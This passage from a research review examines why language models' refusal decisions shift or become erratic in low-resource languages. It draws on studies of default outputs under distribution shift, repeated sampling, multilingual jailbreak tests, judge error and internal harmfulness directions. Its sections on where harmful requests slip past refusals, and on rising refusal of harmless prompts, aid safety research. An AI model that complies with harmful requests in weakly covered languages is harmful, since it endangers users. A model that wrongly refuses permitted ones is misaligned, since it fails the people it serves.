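where *ȳ* is the average score of those examples. The penalty multiplies both the estimated difference and its standard deviation by *n*/(*n* + λ). With λ = 90, that factor is 0.1 for 10 examples and about 0.92 for 1,000.

| Examples in the context | Penalty | Standard deviation over refits | Share of the true difference lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 0.03σ | 0% |
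| 10 | None | 0.32σ | 0% |
| 1,000 | λ = 90 | 0.03σ | 8% |
| 10 | λ = 90 | 0.03σ | 90% |

With the penalty, the model's answers have no more spread in the context with 10 examples than in the one with 1,000, but they center almost on the shared average. Suppose the intended answer to the question about deferring to parents, on a scale from 1 to 10, is 7 in one society and averages 4 over all societies. With 10 examples from that society, the penalized model answers 4.3 on average, and with 1,000 it answers about 6.8. Without the penalty, it would answer 7 on average even with 10 examples, but the answer would depend heavily on which 10 it received.

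Setting λ = 90 makes the standard deviations match. A weaker pull gives some of each effect. With λ = 10, for example, a context with 10 examples loses half of its difference and has a standard deviation of 0.16σ.

Neither outcome is better in every case. For 10 examples and λ = 90, the penalty reduces the expected squared error if the context's true difference from the shared average is below about 0.35σ, and increases it otherwise. A strong penalty therefore helps where the right behavior is the same everywhere, as in refusing to give a lethal dose, provided the shared average is right. It does the most damage where the intended values differ between societies.

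### Falling back on a default answer

A deep network's outputs can move toward a shared value even when training doesn't explicitly penalize differences between contexts. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often approach the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. They call this default output the optimal constant solution.

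They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The shifts included added noise, drawings in place of photographs, skin lesions from patients in other countries, and reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. They also measured how far the network's outputs were from its default answer. This distance shrank as the test sets became less familiar, for two common types of network and three loss functions. To strengthen the shift in the review data, they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, so this dataset gives weaker support than the rest.

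Kang, Setlur and colleagues propose that unfamiliar inputs move a network toward its default answer because the signals they produce weaken as they pass through it. Each layer multiplies the signal from the layer before by a set of weights and adds constants called biases. Training tunes the weights to the few directions in which familiar inputs vary. An unfamiliar input produces signals that lie partly outside those directions, so the weights pass on less of them, and the signal weakens further at each layer. By the last layers, the biases mostly determine the output. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the remaining constants produced an output close to the default answer. They also proved, for a simplified kind of deep network, that signals can easily shrink in this way.

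The default answer depends on what the network learned to predict, so it is cautious only if training made it cautious. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right one of ten image classes, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. Naming any given class earns −3.5 on average over the training data, so abstaining is the best action for a network that ignores its input. As the researchers added noise to the images, the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, trained on the same images but not trained to abstain, kept naming classes however noisy the images were.

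Some unfamiliar inputs don't move a network toward its default output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues made adversarial changes to images of digits, which are small changes computed to mislead the network. The internal signals grew stronger, and the outputs moved away from the default. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces fell back on its default when the images were blurred, but predicted higher ages when they contained scattered specks of noise, possibly because the specks resembled wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can strongly activate a feature that the network learned for another purpose.

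Some networks diverge instead of falling back to a default. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to square numbers between −3 and 3. Given 200, it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000, because it continued in nearly a straight line outside the training range. They expect divergence in networks that can output any number and lack normalization layers, which keep internal signals within bounds. Language models have normalization layers and output probabilities, which cannot diverge in this way, so on this account they are more likely to fall back. Rocha and colleagues consider falling back more dangerous in one respect, since a plausible default arouses less suspicion than an absurd number.

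### When a steady default gives unsteady answers

A model's default output can be a stable probability distribution and still produce conflicting decisions. In classification, the default is the frequency of each label in the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues point out that this distribution usually has much higher entropy than the network's outputs on familiar inputs. If a model samples its decisions from such a distribution, its answers to the same prompt vary more, but it treats different prompts more alike.

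Suppose a model classifies each prompt as one to refuse or one to answer, and half of its training prompts should be refused. In English, the model refuses harmful prompts with probability 0.98 and harmless ones with probability 0.02. In a very unfamiliar language, it reverts to the base rate and refuses every prompt with probability 0.5.

| Language | Refusal rate | Average within-prompt variance | Variance between prompts | Kappa |
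|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Very unfamiliar language | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The overall refusal rate is the same in both languages, but in the unfamiliar one the model is equally likely to refuse or answer any prompt. A theory of predictable behavior can therefore imply less stable alignment with no shift in the overall average, although the averages for harmful and harmless prompts shift in opposite directions.

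If only a tenth of the training prompts call for a refusal, the default probability of refusing is 0.1. In the unfamiliar language, the refusal rate for harmful prompts then falls from 98% to 10%, while the variance across repeated answers to the same prompt rises from 0.02 to only 0.09, so the main effect is a shift in the average refusal rate. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model would answer every harmful request, and its behavior would appear perfectly stable.

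These calculations assume that a language model's choice between refusing and answering works like a classifier's choice between labels. They also assume that unfamiliar languages weaken the signals behind that choice, perhaps including those that mark a request as harmful. Kang, Setlur and colleagues measured the probabilities that networks produced, but did not test repeated answers from a chat assistant.

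### Defaults in fine-tuned language models

A language model's pretraining affects which fine-tuning examples set its default replies. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuning teaches a model to give the answers it already knows from pretraining, but that on questions beyond its knowledge, the model can reduce its training loss only by learning which replies are common for such questions. It later gives the same kinds of reply to other questions it cannot answer.

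A model's answers to unfamiliar questions may depend on how the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data were labeled. One experiment tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, by changing only those labels. When the correct options in the unfamiliar multiple-choice examples were spread evenly over A to D, the model's probabilities approached an even spread as test questions became less familiar. When the examples were labeled half B and half C, its probabilities approached half B and half C.

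A test with open trivia questions gave a similar result. When the researchers labeled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen examples, the model's use of the reply no longer depended on how familiar a question was, so the pattern came from which examples carried the label.

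With reinforcement learning, the model's default on unfamiliar questions depended on the rewards. A correct choice among four options earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess earned −1.75 on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions if abstaining also earned −3, and increasingly abstained if abstaining earned 0. Reward models also developed defaults, rating unfamiliar answers as correct if all their unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, and as wrong if all were wrong answers.

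Some of these defaults give more consistent answers than others. A model that defaults to "I don't know" responds the same way every time, while one that defaults to half B and half C gives conflicting answers when sampled repeatedly. If post-training taught a model to refuse the requests it understood least, it might be consistently overcautious in a poorly covered language. It might instead be erratic there if the hardest training examples mixed refusals and answers with no pattern the model could detect. Kang, Wallace and colleagues did not test either case. Their unfamiliar questions required facts the model didn't know, but otherwise resembled the fine-tuning data.

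Reinforcement learning from human feedback may supply another default, the behavior of a reference model. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, developers usually penalize a model for moving away from this reference model, which is normally the result of supervised fine-tuning. Training then shifts the reference model's probabilities toward replies with higher rewards. If a reward model gave all Swahili replies to a prompt the same score, the assistant would keep the reference model's behavior on that prompt, including how much its replies vary from sample to sample.

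### What each account predicts

Most of the predictions in the table below follow from the results above, but those for rewording variance are less certain. For underspecified training, the closest result is D'Amour and colleagues' analysis of a simple network with random features. A small change to the inputs, chosen to mislead one trained copy, roughly tripled that copy's error but hardly affected another copy that was equally accurate on familiar data. Each copy is therefore vulnerable to different changes in its inputs, and a rewording might happen to be one of them.

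If a model gives a default answer to unfamiliar prompts, the predicted rewording variance depends on how unfamiliar the prompts are. When every wording of a question is unfamiliar enough to trigger the default, the model treats them alike. In a moderately unfamiliar language, one wording might contain a loanword that the model recognizes from English while another does not, which could raise rewording variance.

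| Account | Center | Sampling variance | Rewording variance | Between-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified training | Shifts differently in each run | No clear prediction | May rise | Rises |
| Pull toward a shared average | Shifts toward that average | No change | No change | Stays low |
| Mixed default, such as half refusals | Shifts toward the default's refusal rate | Rises | May rise at first, then falls | Stays low |
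| One-sided default, such as always refusing | Shifts toward that decision | Low once the default takes over | May rise at first, then falls | Stays low |

If a model's answers vary more across repeated samples, that is evidence for a mixed default rather than a pull toward a shared average. If the answers stay consistent but their average shifts, the cause is harder to identify, because a one-sided default, a pull toward a shared average, or a single training run of an underspecified recipe could each produce that result. Retraining the model would help distinguish these explanations, but outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model.

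### How far these results apply to large models

Many of the experiments used networks that were far smaller than today's assistants and often had no general pretraining. Pretraining may reduce the differences between runs. Runs of BiT, which had a larger pretraining dataset, disagreed less than runs of ResNet-50 on images with unusual settings (25% against 51%), though their accuracy on images with altered contrast still varied widely. *PolyPythias* (2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of small language models and found that training was mostly consistent, with a few outlier runs.

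Models may remain less predictable on text that is rare in their training data. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds gave to the next piece of text. Larger models diverged for a period and then grew more alike again late in training, but the smallest models never did. Models converged faster and more reliably on frequent pieces of text than on rare ones. The study did not compare languages, but text in a low-resource language presumably contains many pieces that are rare in the training data.

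Refusals also depend on the training run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that small models with the same data and safety training refused noticeably different prompts when their pretraining seeds differed, but nearly the same prompts when only their post-training seeds differed. The seed used in later fine-tuning can still affect overall safety. The most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) was a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. At an ordinary randomness setting, the variation from training and from sampling added up.

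The size of the shift also matters. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied transformers (the type of network behind language models) that make predictions from tables of data. They proved that certain signs of lost confidence must appear when inputs are extremely unlike the training data. The shifts in the ten benchmarks they checked were too mild to meet the theorem's condition, although the mechanism behind it appeared in nine of them. A request in Swahili is also a mild shift for a model that saw Swahili in pretraining. The model may understand the request well and lack only examples of how to respond, a combination that none of these theories addresses directly.

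The closest experiment on larger models concerns accuracy in Greek. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models of 20 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, which they treat as a low-resource language. Three training runs of one configuration, differing only in seed, reached accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, though all three resulting models reasoned in Greek. In one comparison, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that a model labeled as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. The seed had apparently changed the model's default, which the theory of a predictable default does not cover. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not repeat the experiment with English training data, so it is unclear whether the seed matters more in Greek.

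## Refusal decisions under repeated sampling

Even in English, where safety data is most plentiful, models often refuse a harmful prompt on some attempts and comply on others. The English results are therefore the baseline for judging other languages.

### How often decisions flip in English

Larsen sent 876 direct harmful requests, taken from the standard test sets AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures (randomness settings) and five random seeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer hedged with warnings, or a full answer.

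Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of its replies that carry the most common label:

index = max(refusals, partial answers, full answers) / 20

A prompt with 20 refusals scores 1, and one with 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers scores 0.5. A decision flip means that the 20 replies don't all have the same label.

| Model | Refusal rate | Mean stability index | Prompts with a flip |
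|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 0.965 | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.944 | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 0.938 | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.938 | 27.7% |

Qwen 3 refused the most prompts and also changed its decision between samples on the most prompts. The refusal rates alone would suggest the opposite, because a rate of 78.5% allows more than twice as much variance as one of 92.5% (0.169 versus 0.069).

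Stability depended heavily on the topic. The index was 0.568 for copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics, and 0.990 for self-harm requests. The self-harm figure is rough because Larsen sorted prompts into topics by keyword and had only 15 about self-harm. The gap is still very wide, and Larsen suggests that safety training leaves copyright unusually ambiguous. Prompts with plainly dangerous words were slightly more stable than others, which fits that explanation. It is not clear whether copyright is also a topic with few training examples.

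However, copyright prompts are a poor way to compare languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B reproduces English lyrics on request but cannot write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. It fails to supply them in Yoruba because it lacks the ability, not because it refuses, and a model that always fails for that reason could look very stable.

Larsen's method produces higher flip rates than sampling variance alone would. The 20 settings mix four temperatures, so some flips reflect a change of temperature. When Larsen compared only the five seeds at a single temperature, the models flipped on an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Using three labels also raises the rate. Across all 20 settings, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% with partial answers counted as full answers, and 11.4% with partial answers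 counted as refusals.

Some flips came from the judge. Among prompts whose five replies at temperature 0 were exactly the same, Larsen found that the judge gave conflicting labels for 1 of 643 with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware's calculations. Llama gave five identical replies to 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

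An early random choice can determine whether a model refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For 32 prompts on which the decision varied, the study cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model continue ten times from each. In many cases the decision hardly varied after the first sentence, although for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B it became fixed more gradually. A model that is almost equally likely to begin in either of two ways can therefore refuse a prompt in one sample and comply with it in another.

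### A test in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues carried out the most direct multilingual test. They gave the 315 MultiJail prompts in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly small or fast versions that newer models have since overtaken. Each model ran under up to four sampling settings, with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3, making 61 configurations. The researchers collected ten replies to each prompt in each language from every configuration, about 1.9 million in total.

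OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged whether each reply was safe. Each configuration used the same temperature in all ten languages, so differences between languages cannot come from the sampling settings.

To analyze the replies, Zhang, Patel and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to separate how able the students are from how hard the questions are. Here the configurations are the students, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe reply is a correct answer. The probability that configuration *j* replies safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

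P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = αᵢ(θⱼ + δⱼL − βᵢ − γL − τᵢL)

| Term | Meaning | Value in English |
|---|---|---|
| θⱼ | How safe the configuration is in general | Estimated |
| δⱼL | How much safer or less safe this configuration is in language *L* than its general level suggests | 0 |
| βᵢ | How hard the prompt is to handle safely | Estimated |
| γL | Difficulty that language *L* adds to every prompt | 0 |
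| τᵢL | Extra difficulty of this one prompt in language *L* | 0 |
| αᵢ | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones | Estimated, and the same in all languages |

Suppose α is 1 and a configuration's safety exceeds a prompt's difficulty by 3 in English. The chance of a safe reply is then 95%. In a language that adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt, the chance falls to 92%. If that language adds a further 2 to the difficulty of this prompt, the chance falls to 62%, and repeated samples often give conflicting answers.

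Estimating γ and τ separately requires a further assumption, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from each of its τ values would leave every probability unchanged. Zhang, Patel and colleagues therefore picked 40 anchor prompts that seemed about equally hard across languages, after allowing for γ, and held their τ near zero. When they tested this procedure on simulated data with realistic gaps, 2.5% of the chosen anchors were mistakes if a tenth of the prompts had true gaps, rising to 27% if half did. The split of a difference between the language and individual prompts is therefore less certain than the difference itself.

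The equation describes the average of a model's decisions but does not represent their spread separately, since z also determines the variance. A language can make a prompt harder, but α is the same in every language, so the equation cannot describe decisions that become less repeatable while their average stays the same. Evidence about spread has to come from the repeated answers.

### Steady gaps between languages

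Many of the gaps for individual prompts were steady, which is consistent with a shifted center for each of those prompts. Zhang, Patel and colleagues divided the ten rounds of answers into groups and fitted the model to each. The estimates of τ had a correlation of about 0.89 between groups. If a prompt was unusually hard in Bengali in one group, it was usually hard in the next too.

Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so most of the variation was between individual prompts. The largest gaps were more often on prompts about physical matters, such as theft and weapons, than on prompts about discrimination. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the anchor set were harder to handle safely than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in each of the other seven languages. Most prompts in every language were therefore no harder to handle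 safely than in English.

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations, and it had the highest failure rate when Zhang, Patel and colleagues pooled all the configurations. Their choice of English as the reference language made little difference. When they used any other language as the reference, English was still the least safe for 19 to 22 configurations.

xAI's Grok models showed the effect most clearly. Over all 16 Grok configurations, 22.0% of English replies were unsafe, against 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference came from the versions that answer without reasoning first.

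| Grok configurations | Unsafe replies in English | Unsafe replies in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| With reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% |

Grok cannot account for all 22 configurations, because only 16 are Grok and at least six belong to other developers. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found the same reversal on a second set of prompts, XSafety, but have no explanation of how the models produce it. The harmful prompts may be most effective in English because people wrote them in English. The researchers consider this unlikely because XSafety's makers translated their prompts by a different method. However, the XSafety prompts also began in English, so the second test does not rule this out.

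Other tests also find exceptions to the rule that models are safest in English. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), AfriqueQwen, one of several models tested in African languages, complied with harmful requests most noticeably in English. The UK AI Security Institute describes a joint test in which AI agents did slightly better in English overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, but did worse in English than in other languages in some cases.

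Newer models show the reversal only weakly. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared safety scores on 670 English prompts with scores on the full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English.

| Model | Score in English | Score in all four languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 |

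Grok 4.3 scored the same on both sets. DeepSeek V3.2 did slightly better on the full set, and since a quarter of that set is English, its advantage in the other three languages was about 0.04. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost no failures, so their replies could hardly vary between safe and unsafe. On these prompts at least, their safety was neither shifted nor unstable.

### More conflicting answers in low-resource languages

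The repeated answers in Zhang, Patel and colleagues' study also show how predictable each decision was. Low-resource languages had higher response entropy than high-resource ones and a larger share of boundary prompts, which a configuration sometimes handled safely and sometimes did not. Javanese, Bengali and Swahili stood out on both measures. The appendix charts these results without giving a number for each language, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

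The pooled results suggest that a higher average failure rate does not explain why failures were harder to predict in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili. Failures in these languages were less frequent overall than in English, which had the highest failure rate of the ten languages and so the most room for variation. Yet English had the lowest entropy, and its failures tended to recur on the same prompts.

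Pooling alone could produce this pattern, though, if Grok supplied many of the English failures and made them very consistently. Suppose the 45 other configurations fail 3% of the time in English and 5% in Swahili. With Grok's actual rates added, the pooled failure rate is 8.0% in English and 7.5% in Swahili, so English looks worse overall. If Grok never changed its decision on a repeated prompt, all the variance would come from the other configurations. Their variance would be about 63% higher in Swahili only because their average failure rate was higher there, even with the same kappa in both languages.

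Grok was less consistent than that. Zhang, Patel and colleagues measured how often each model agreed with itself across temperature settings, using kappa. It was 0.76 and 0.68 for the two Grok models without reasoning, 0.59 and 0.57 for the two with reasoning, and the median for all models was 0.59. If Grok were only as repeatable as the other configurations, the failure rates in the example would make the variance 2% higher in Swahili. Grok could therefore explain a small difference in spread, but it could explain a large one only if its decisions were almost perfectly repeatable.

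This makes a real loss of stability the more likely explanation, though the question isn't settled. The published kappa values compare temperature settings within each model, with all ten languages combined. Calculating kappa for repeated answers in each language, with and without Grok, would be a much stronger test.

### Why safer models had more entropy

The correlation of 0.59 between safety and entropy, mentioned earlier, makes sense if models fail in different ways, though it seems odd if entropy is a sign of weak safety training. Suppose one model has, in effect, a permissive rule: it always complies with 35% of harmful prompts and always refuses the rest. It fails often, but its entropy is zero. A second model has, in effect, a strict rule that it occasionally breaks. It always refuses half of the prompts and has a 10% chance of complying with each of the others, so it fails only 5%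 of the time, but its average entropy is 0.23 bits.

Grok's versions without reasoning resembled the first model more than most others did. Larsen's results fit the same explanation, since Qwen 3 both refused and flipped the most.

The 61 configurations are weaker evidence for the correlation than 61 separate models would be, because they are variants of only 16 models and changing the temperature barely altered a model's estimated safety. Four of the 16 models are versions of Grok, so one developer's approach strongly influences the result.

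Higher entropy in a language therefore does not necessarily mean that a model does more harm in that language. Grok gave unsafe replies in Bengali a little over half as often as in English.

### Misunderstood prompts

A model that only partly understands Javanese might refuse a request on one attempt and misunderstand it on the next. To see how often models misunderstood, Zhang, Patel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini check all of Grok's replies in four languages for signs that Grok had not understood the language, such as a request for a translation or an answer unrelated to the prompt.

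| Language | Replies that showed incomprehension | Unsafe replies | Unsafe replies after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |

The correction removes replies that showed incomprehension and those that xAI's service had blocked. It changes each failure rate by less than one percentage point, so confused replies in other languages do not explain Grok's higher failure rate in English. The check also bears on entropy, because Grok misunderstood Bengali hardly more often than English, yet Bengali was among the three least predictable languages in the study as a whole. Incomprehension may contribute more to entropy in Javanese.

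In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open models 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali. The judge could classify every English reply as either a refusal or an answer. In Somali, the judge could not classify 91 of the replies from Aya 23 8B, 81 from Llama 3.1 8B, 71 from Qwen 2.5 7B and 30 from Gemma 2 9B, because they were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, also read the models' replies to 50 harmless Somali prompts and judged only 6% of Llama's to be on topic.

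Automatic checks can miss this problem. *Minionese* (2026), a test in 18 languages, reports that nearly all replies from its three open models, two of which were the same Llama and Qwen models, were coherent. But it counted a reply as coherent if software identified its language as the right one or English, its characters were valid and it was at least 20 characters long. Fluent-looking text unrelated to the question would pass. For models this weak in a language, the number of refusals is weak evidence of whether their safety training is stable, because most of the non-refusals are not decisions to help.

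### Flawed translations

A translation that softens a harmful request can make a clear case doubtful, and doubtful cases produce conflicting decisions. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable faults in another 66, together 11% of the prompts. In one Bengali prompt, "drugs" had been translated as "medicine".

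Bad translations distorted some results. The lowest-rated translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for those with good ratings, and six of the 50 most extreme cases were serious mistranslations. Over the whole set, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Even excellent translations could change how a request came across. Of 30 extreme cases with perfect ratings, the native speakers thought 12 involved either an idea foreign to the culture, such as an American Social Security number, or a request that seemed less threatening there.

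These checks concern gaps in the average, not entropy. They make it unlikely that translation explains most of the steady differences between languages, but they don't show how many prompts in Bengali or Javanese fall on the boundary because a translator made the request less clear. Prompts written by native speakers in each language, matched for how plainly harmful they are, would help answer that.

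### Random errors by the judge

Even a low rate of random scoring errors can create many false boundary prompts. Suppose the judge mislabels 1% of replies at random. Among prompts that the model refuses all ten times, about 10% will then seem to have received conflicting decisions. With a 3% error rate, about 26% will.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues had three AI judges score the same 9,450 replies and measured their agreement with kappa, which was 0.78 in English, 0.72 in Swahili, 0.68 in Bengali and 0.66 in Javanese. Two judges may consistently apply different standards, so their disagreement doesn't directly measure random error by either one. But the judges disagreed most in two of the three languages that had the most conflicting answers, so scoring may have exaggerated the gap between languages.

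Inconsistent scoring probably does not explain all of the unpredictability. The judges agreed slightly less in Chinese (0.71) than in Swahili, but Swahili was in the unpredictable group and Chinese was not. Researchers could settle the question by repeating Larsen's check in each language, scoring the same reply several times and subtracting the judge's own inconsistency from the total.

### Few other studies repeat their prompts

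Few other studies have sampled repeated answers in low-resource languages, so Zhang, Patel and colleagues' entropy result has little independent support. The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) calls for more research on how consistent models are within languages other than English.

Recent multilingual safety tests mostly collect one reply per prompt. Dahir did so at temperature 0, and *Minionese* likewise had its models always choose the most probable continuation. *IndicSafe* (2026) collected one reply from each of ten models to each of 6,000 prompts across 12 South Asian languages, for a total of 60,000. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* describes severe instability in Twi, a language of Ghana, but uses the word to mean repetition, copied prompts and invented content within a reply, not a decision that changes between attempts.

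*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open models by safety institutes and other public bodies in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The testers ran the test three times in English and twice in Japanese, judged the runs consistent enough, and based their results on a single run per language. The paper also mentions preliminary repeat runs in Mandarin Chinese, but none in Swahili, Telugu or Farsi, which are more relevant to this question. Similar total scores across runs also wouldn't show that individual decisions were stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

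A pilot by Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, suggests how misleading a single answer per prompt can be. They compared two ways of translating part of an English prompt and took two answers to each version from Google's Gemini. For one group of 38 harmful requests, the rate of unsafe replies differed between the versions by 7.9 percentage points in the first set of answers and was the same in the second. For another group of 53, the difference grew from 5.7 points to 11.3. Swings of this size are not surprising in such small groups. The main study used 190 harmful requests in combinations of English, Chinese and Spanish, and took one answer to each prompt at temperature 0.

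## How a weaker refusal signal could produce both effects

A shifted average and a wider spread may have a common cause. A model has to detect that a request is harmful before it can refuse it for that reason, and researchers can measure the strength of this harmfulness signal. If the signal is weaker in some languages, the model will refuse harmful requests less often in those languages, and its decisions may also become less predictable.

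### Reading the signal inside a model

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To find a signal of harmfulness, researchers run the model on many harmful and many harmless prompts. They average the activations for each group at one layer, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction that points from harmless prompts toward harmful ones. A new prompt's harmfulness score is

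*s* = *h* · *v*

where *h* is the prompt's activations and *v* is the direction with its length set to 1. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A high score means that the activations resemble those for harmful prompts.

Such a direction can affect what a model does. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) induced refusals of harmless instructions by adding one to a model's activations.

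However, recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a direction for each. Strengthening the harmfulness direction can make a model judge a harmless instruction harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing that judgment. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and a similar structure across five model families. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal involves more than one direction, so any single score is a simplification.

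### Refusals and harmfulness scores in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured refusals and harmfulness scores in three open models. They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts per language, machine-translated from English. They grouped the languages by share of Common Crawl, with ten high-resource languages above 1%, seven medium-resource languages between 0.1% and 1%, and six low-resource languages below 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

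| Tier | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average | Average for harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% | 1.1% |
| Medium | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 1.7% |
| Low | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The table shows refusal rates, for harmless prompts in the last column and harmful prompts in the others. From the high to the low tier, refusals of harmful prompts halved while refusals of harmless ones rose ninefold. The models therefore became worse at treating the two kinds of prompt differently, rather than simply more permissive.

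Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two possibilities. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. If *H* is the refusal rate for harmful prompts and *F* the rate for harmless ones, then

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d*′ means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt better, and a higher *c* means that it is more reluctant to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that changing a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) mainly changed *c*.

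Language seems to change *d*′ more than *c*. From the averages in the table, *d*′ is about 3.5 in the high tier, 2.9 in the medium tier and 1.1 in the low tier, while *c* rises only from about 0.57 to 0.72. These values are rough because each average combines three models and several languages. Yoruba also disproportionately affects the low-tier averages, since Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba prompts and Gemma 30.4%. Without Yoruba, *d*′ in the low tier is still only about 1.4.

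Aziz and colleagues then tested whether the models had failed to detect the harm or had detected it without refusing. They computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages, at the layer where it most influenced each model's refusals, and used it to score prompts in the other languages. They evaluated the scores by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

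Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above the chance level of 0.5. In some languages with a high AUC, the models refused few harmful requests, even though their activations distinguished these requests from harmless ones. The separation was still imperfect, since at an AUC of 0.85 a harmless prompt scores higher than a harmful one in 15% of pairs.

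In all three models, harmful prompts also scored lower on average in low-resource languages. When Aziz and colleagues strengthened the signal by adding the direction to the activations, the models refused more harmful prompts. In Qwen, low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones to reach their highest refusal rates. This experiment is stronger evidence than the scores alone because the researchers changed the signal and measured the effect on refusals.

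### Failures that a weak signal does not explain

Strengthening the signal did not prevent every failure. In a further test, Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier to flag harmful prompts and strengthened the signal only for those it flagged. The classifier had flagged 67.8% of the harmful prompts that Qwen still did not refuse, compared with 50.3% for Llama and 6.3% for Gemma. Gemma's remaining failures were therefore mostly on prompts the classifier missed, while most of Qwen's occurred even though the classifier had flagged the prompt and the signal had been strengthened.

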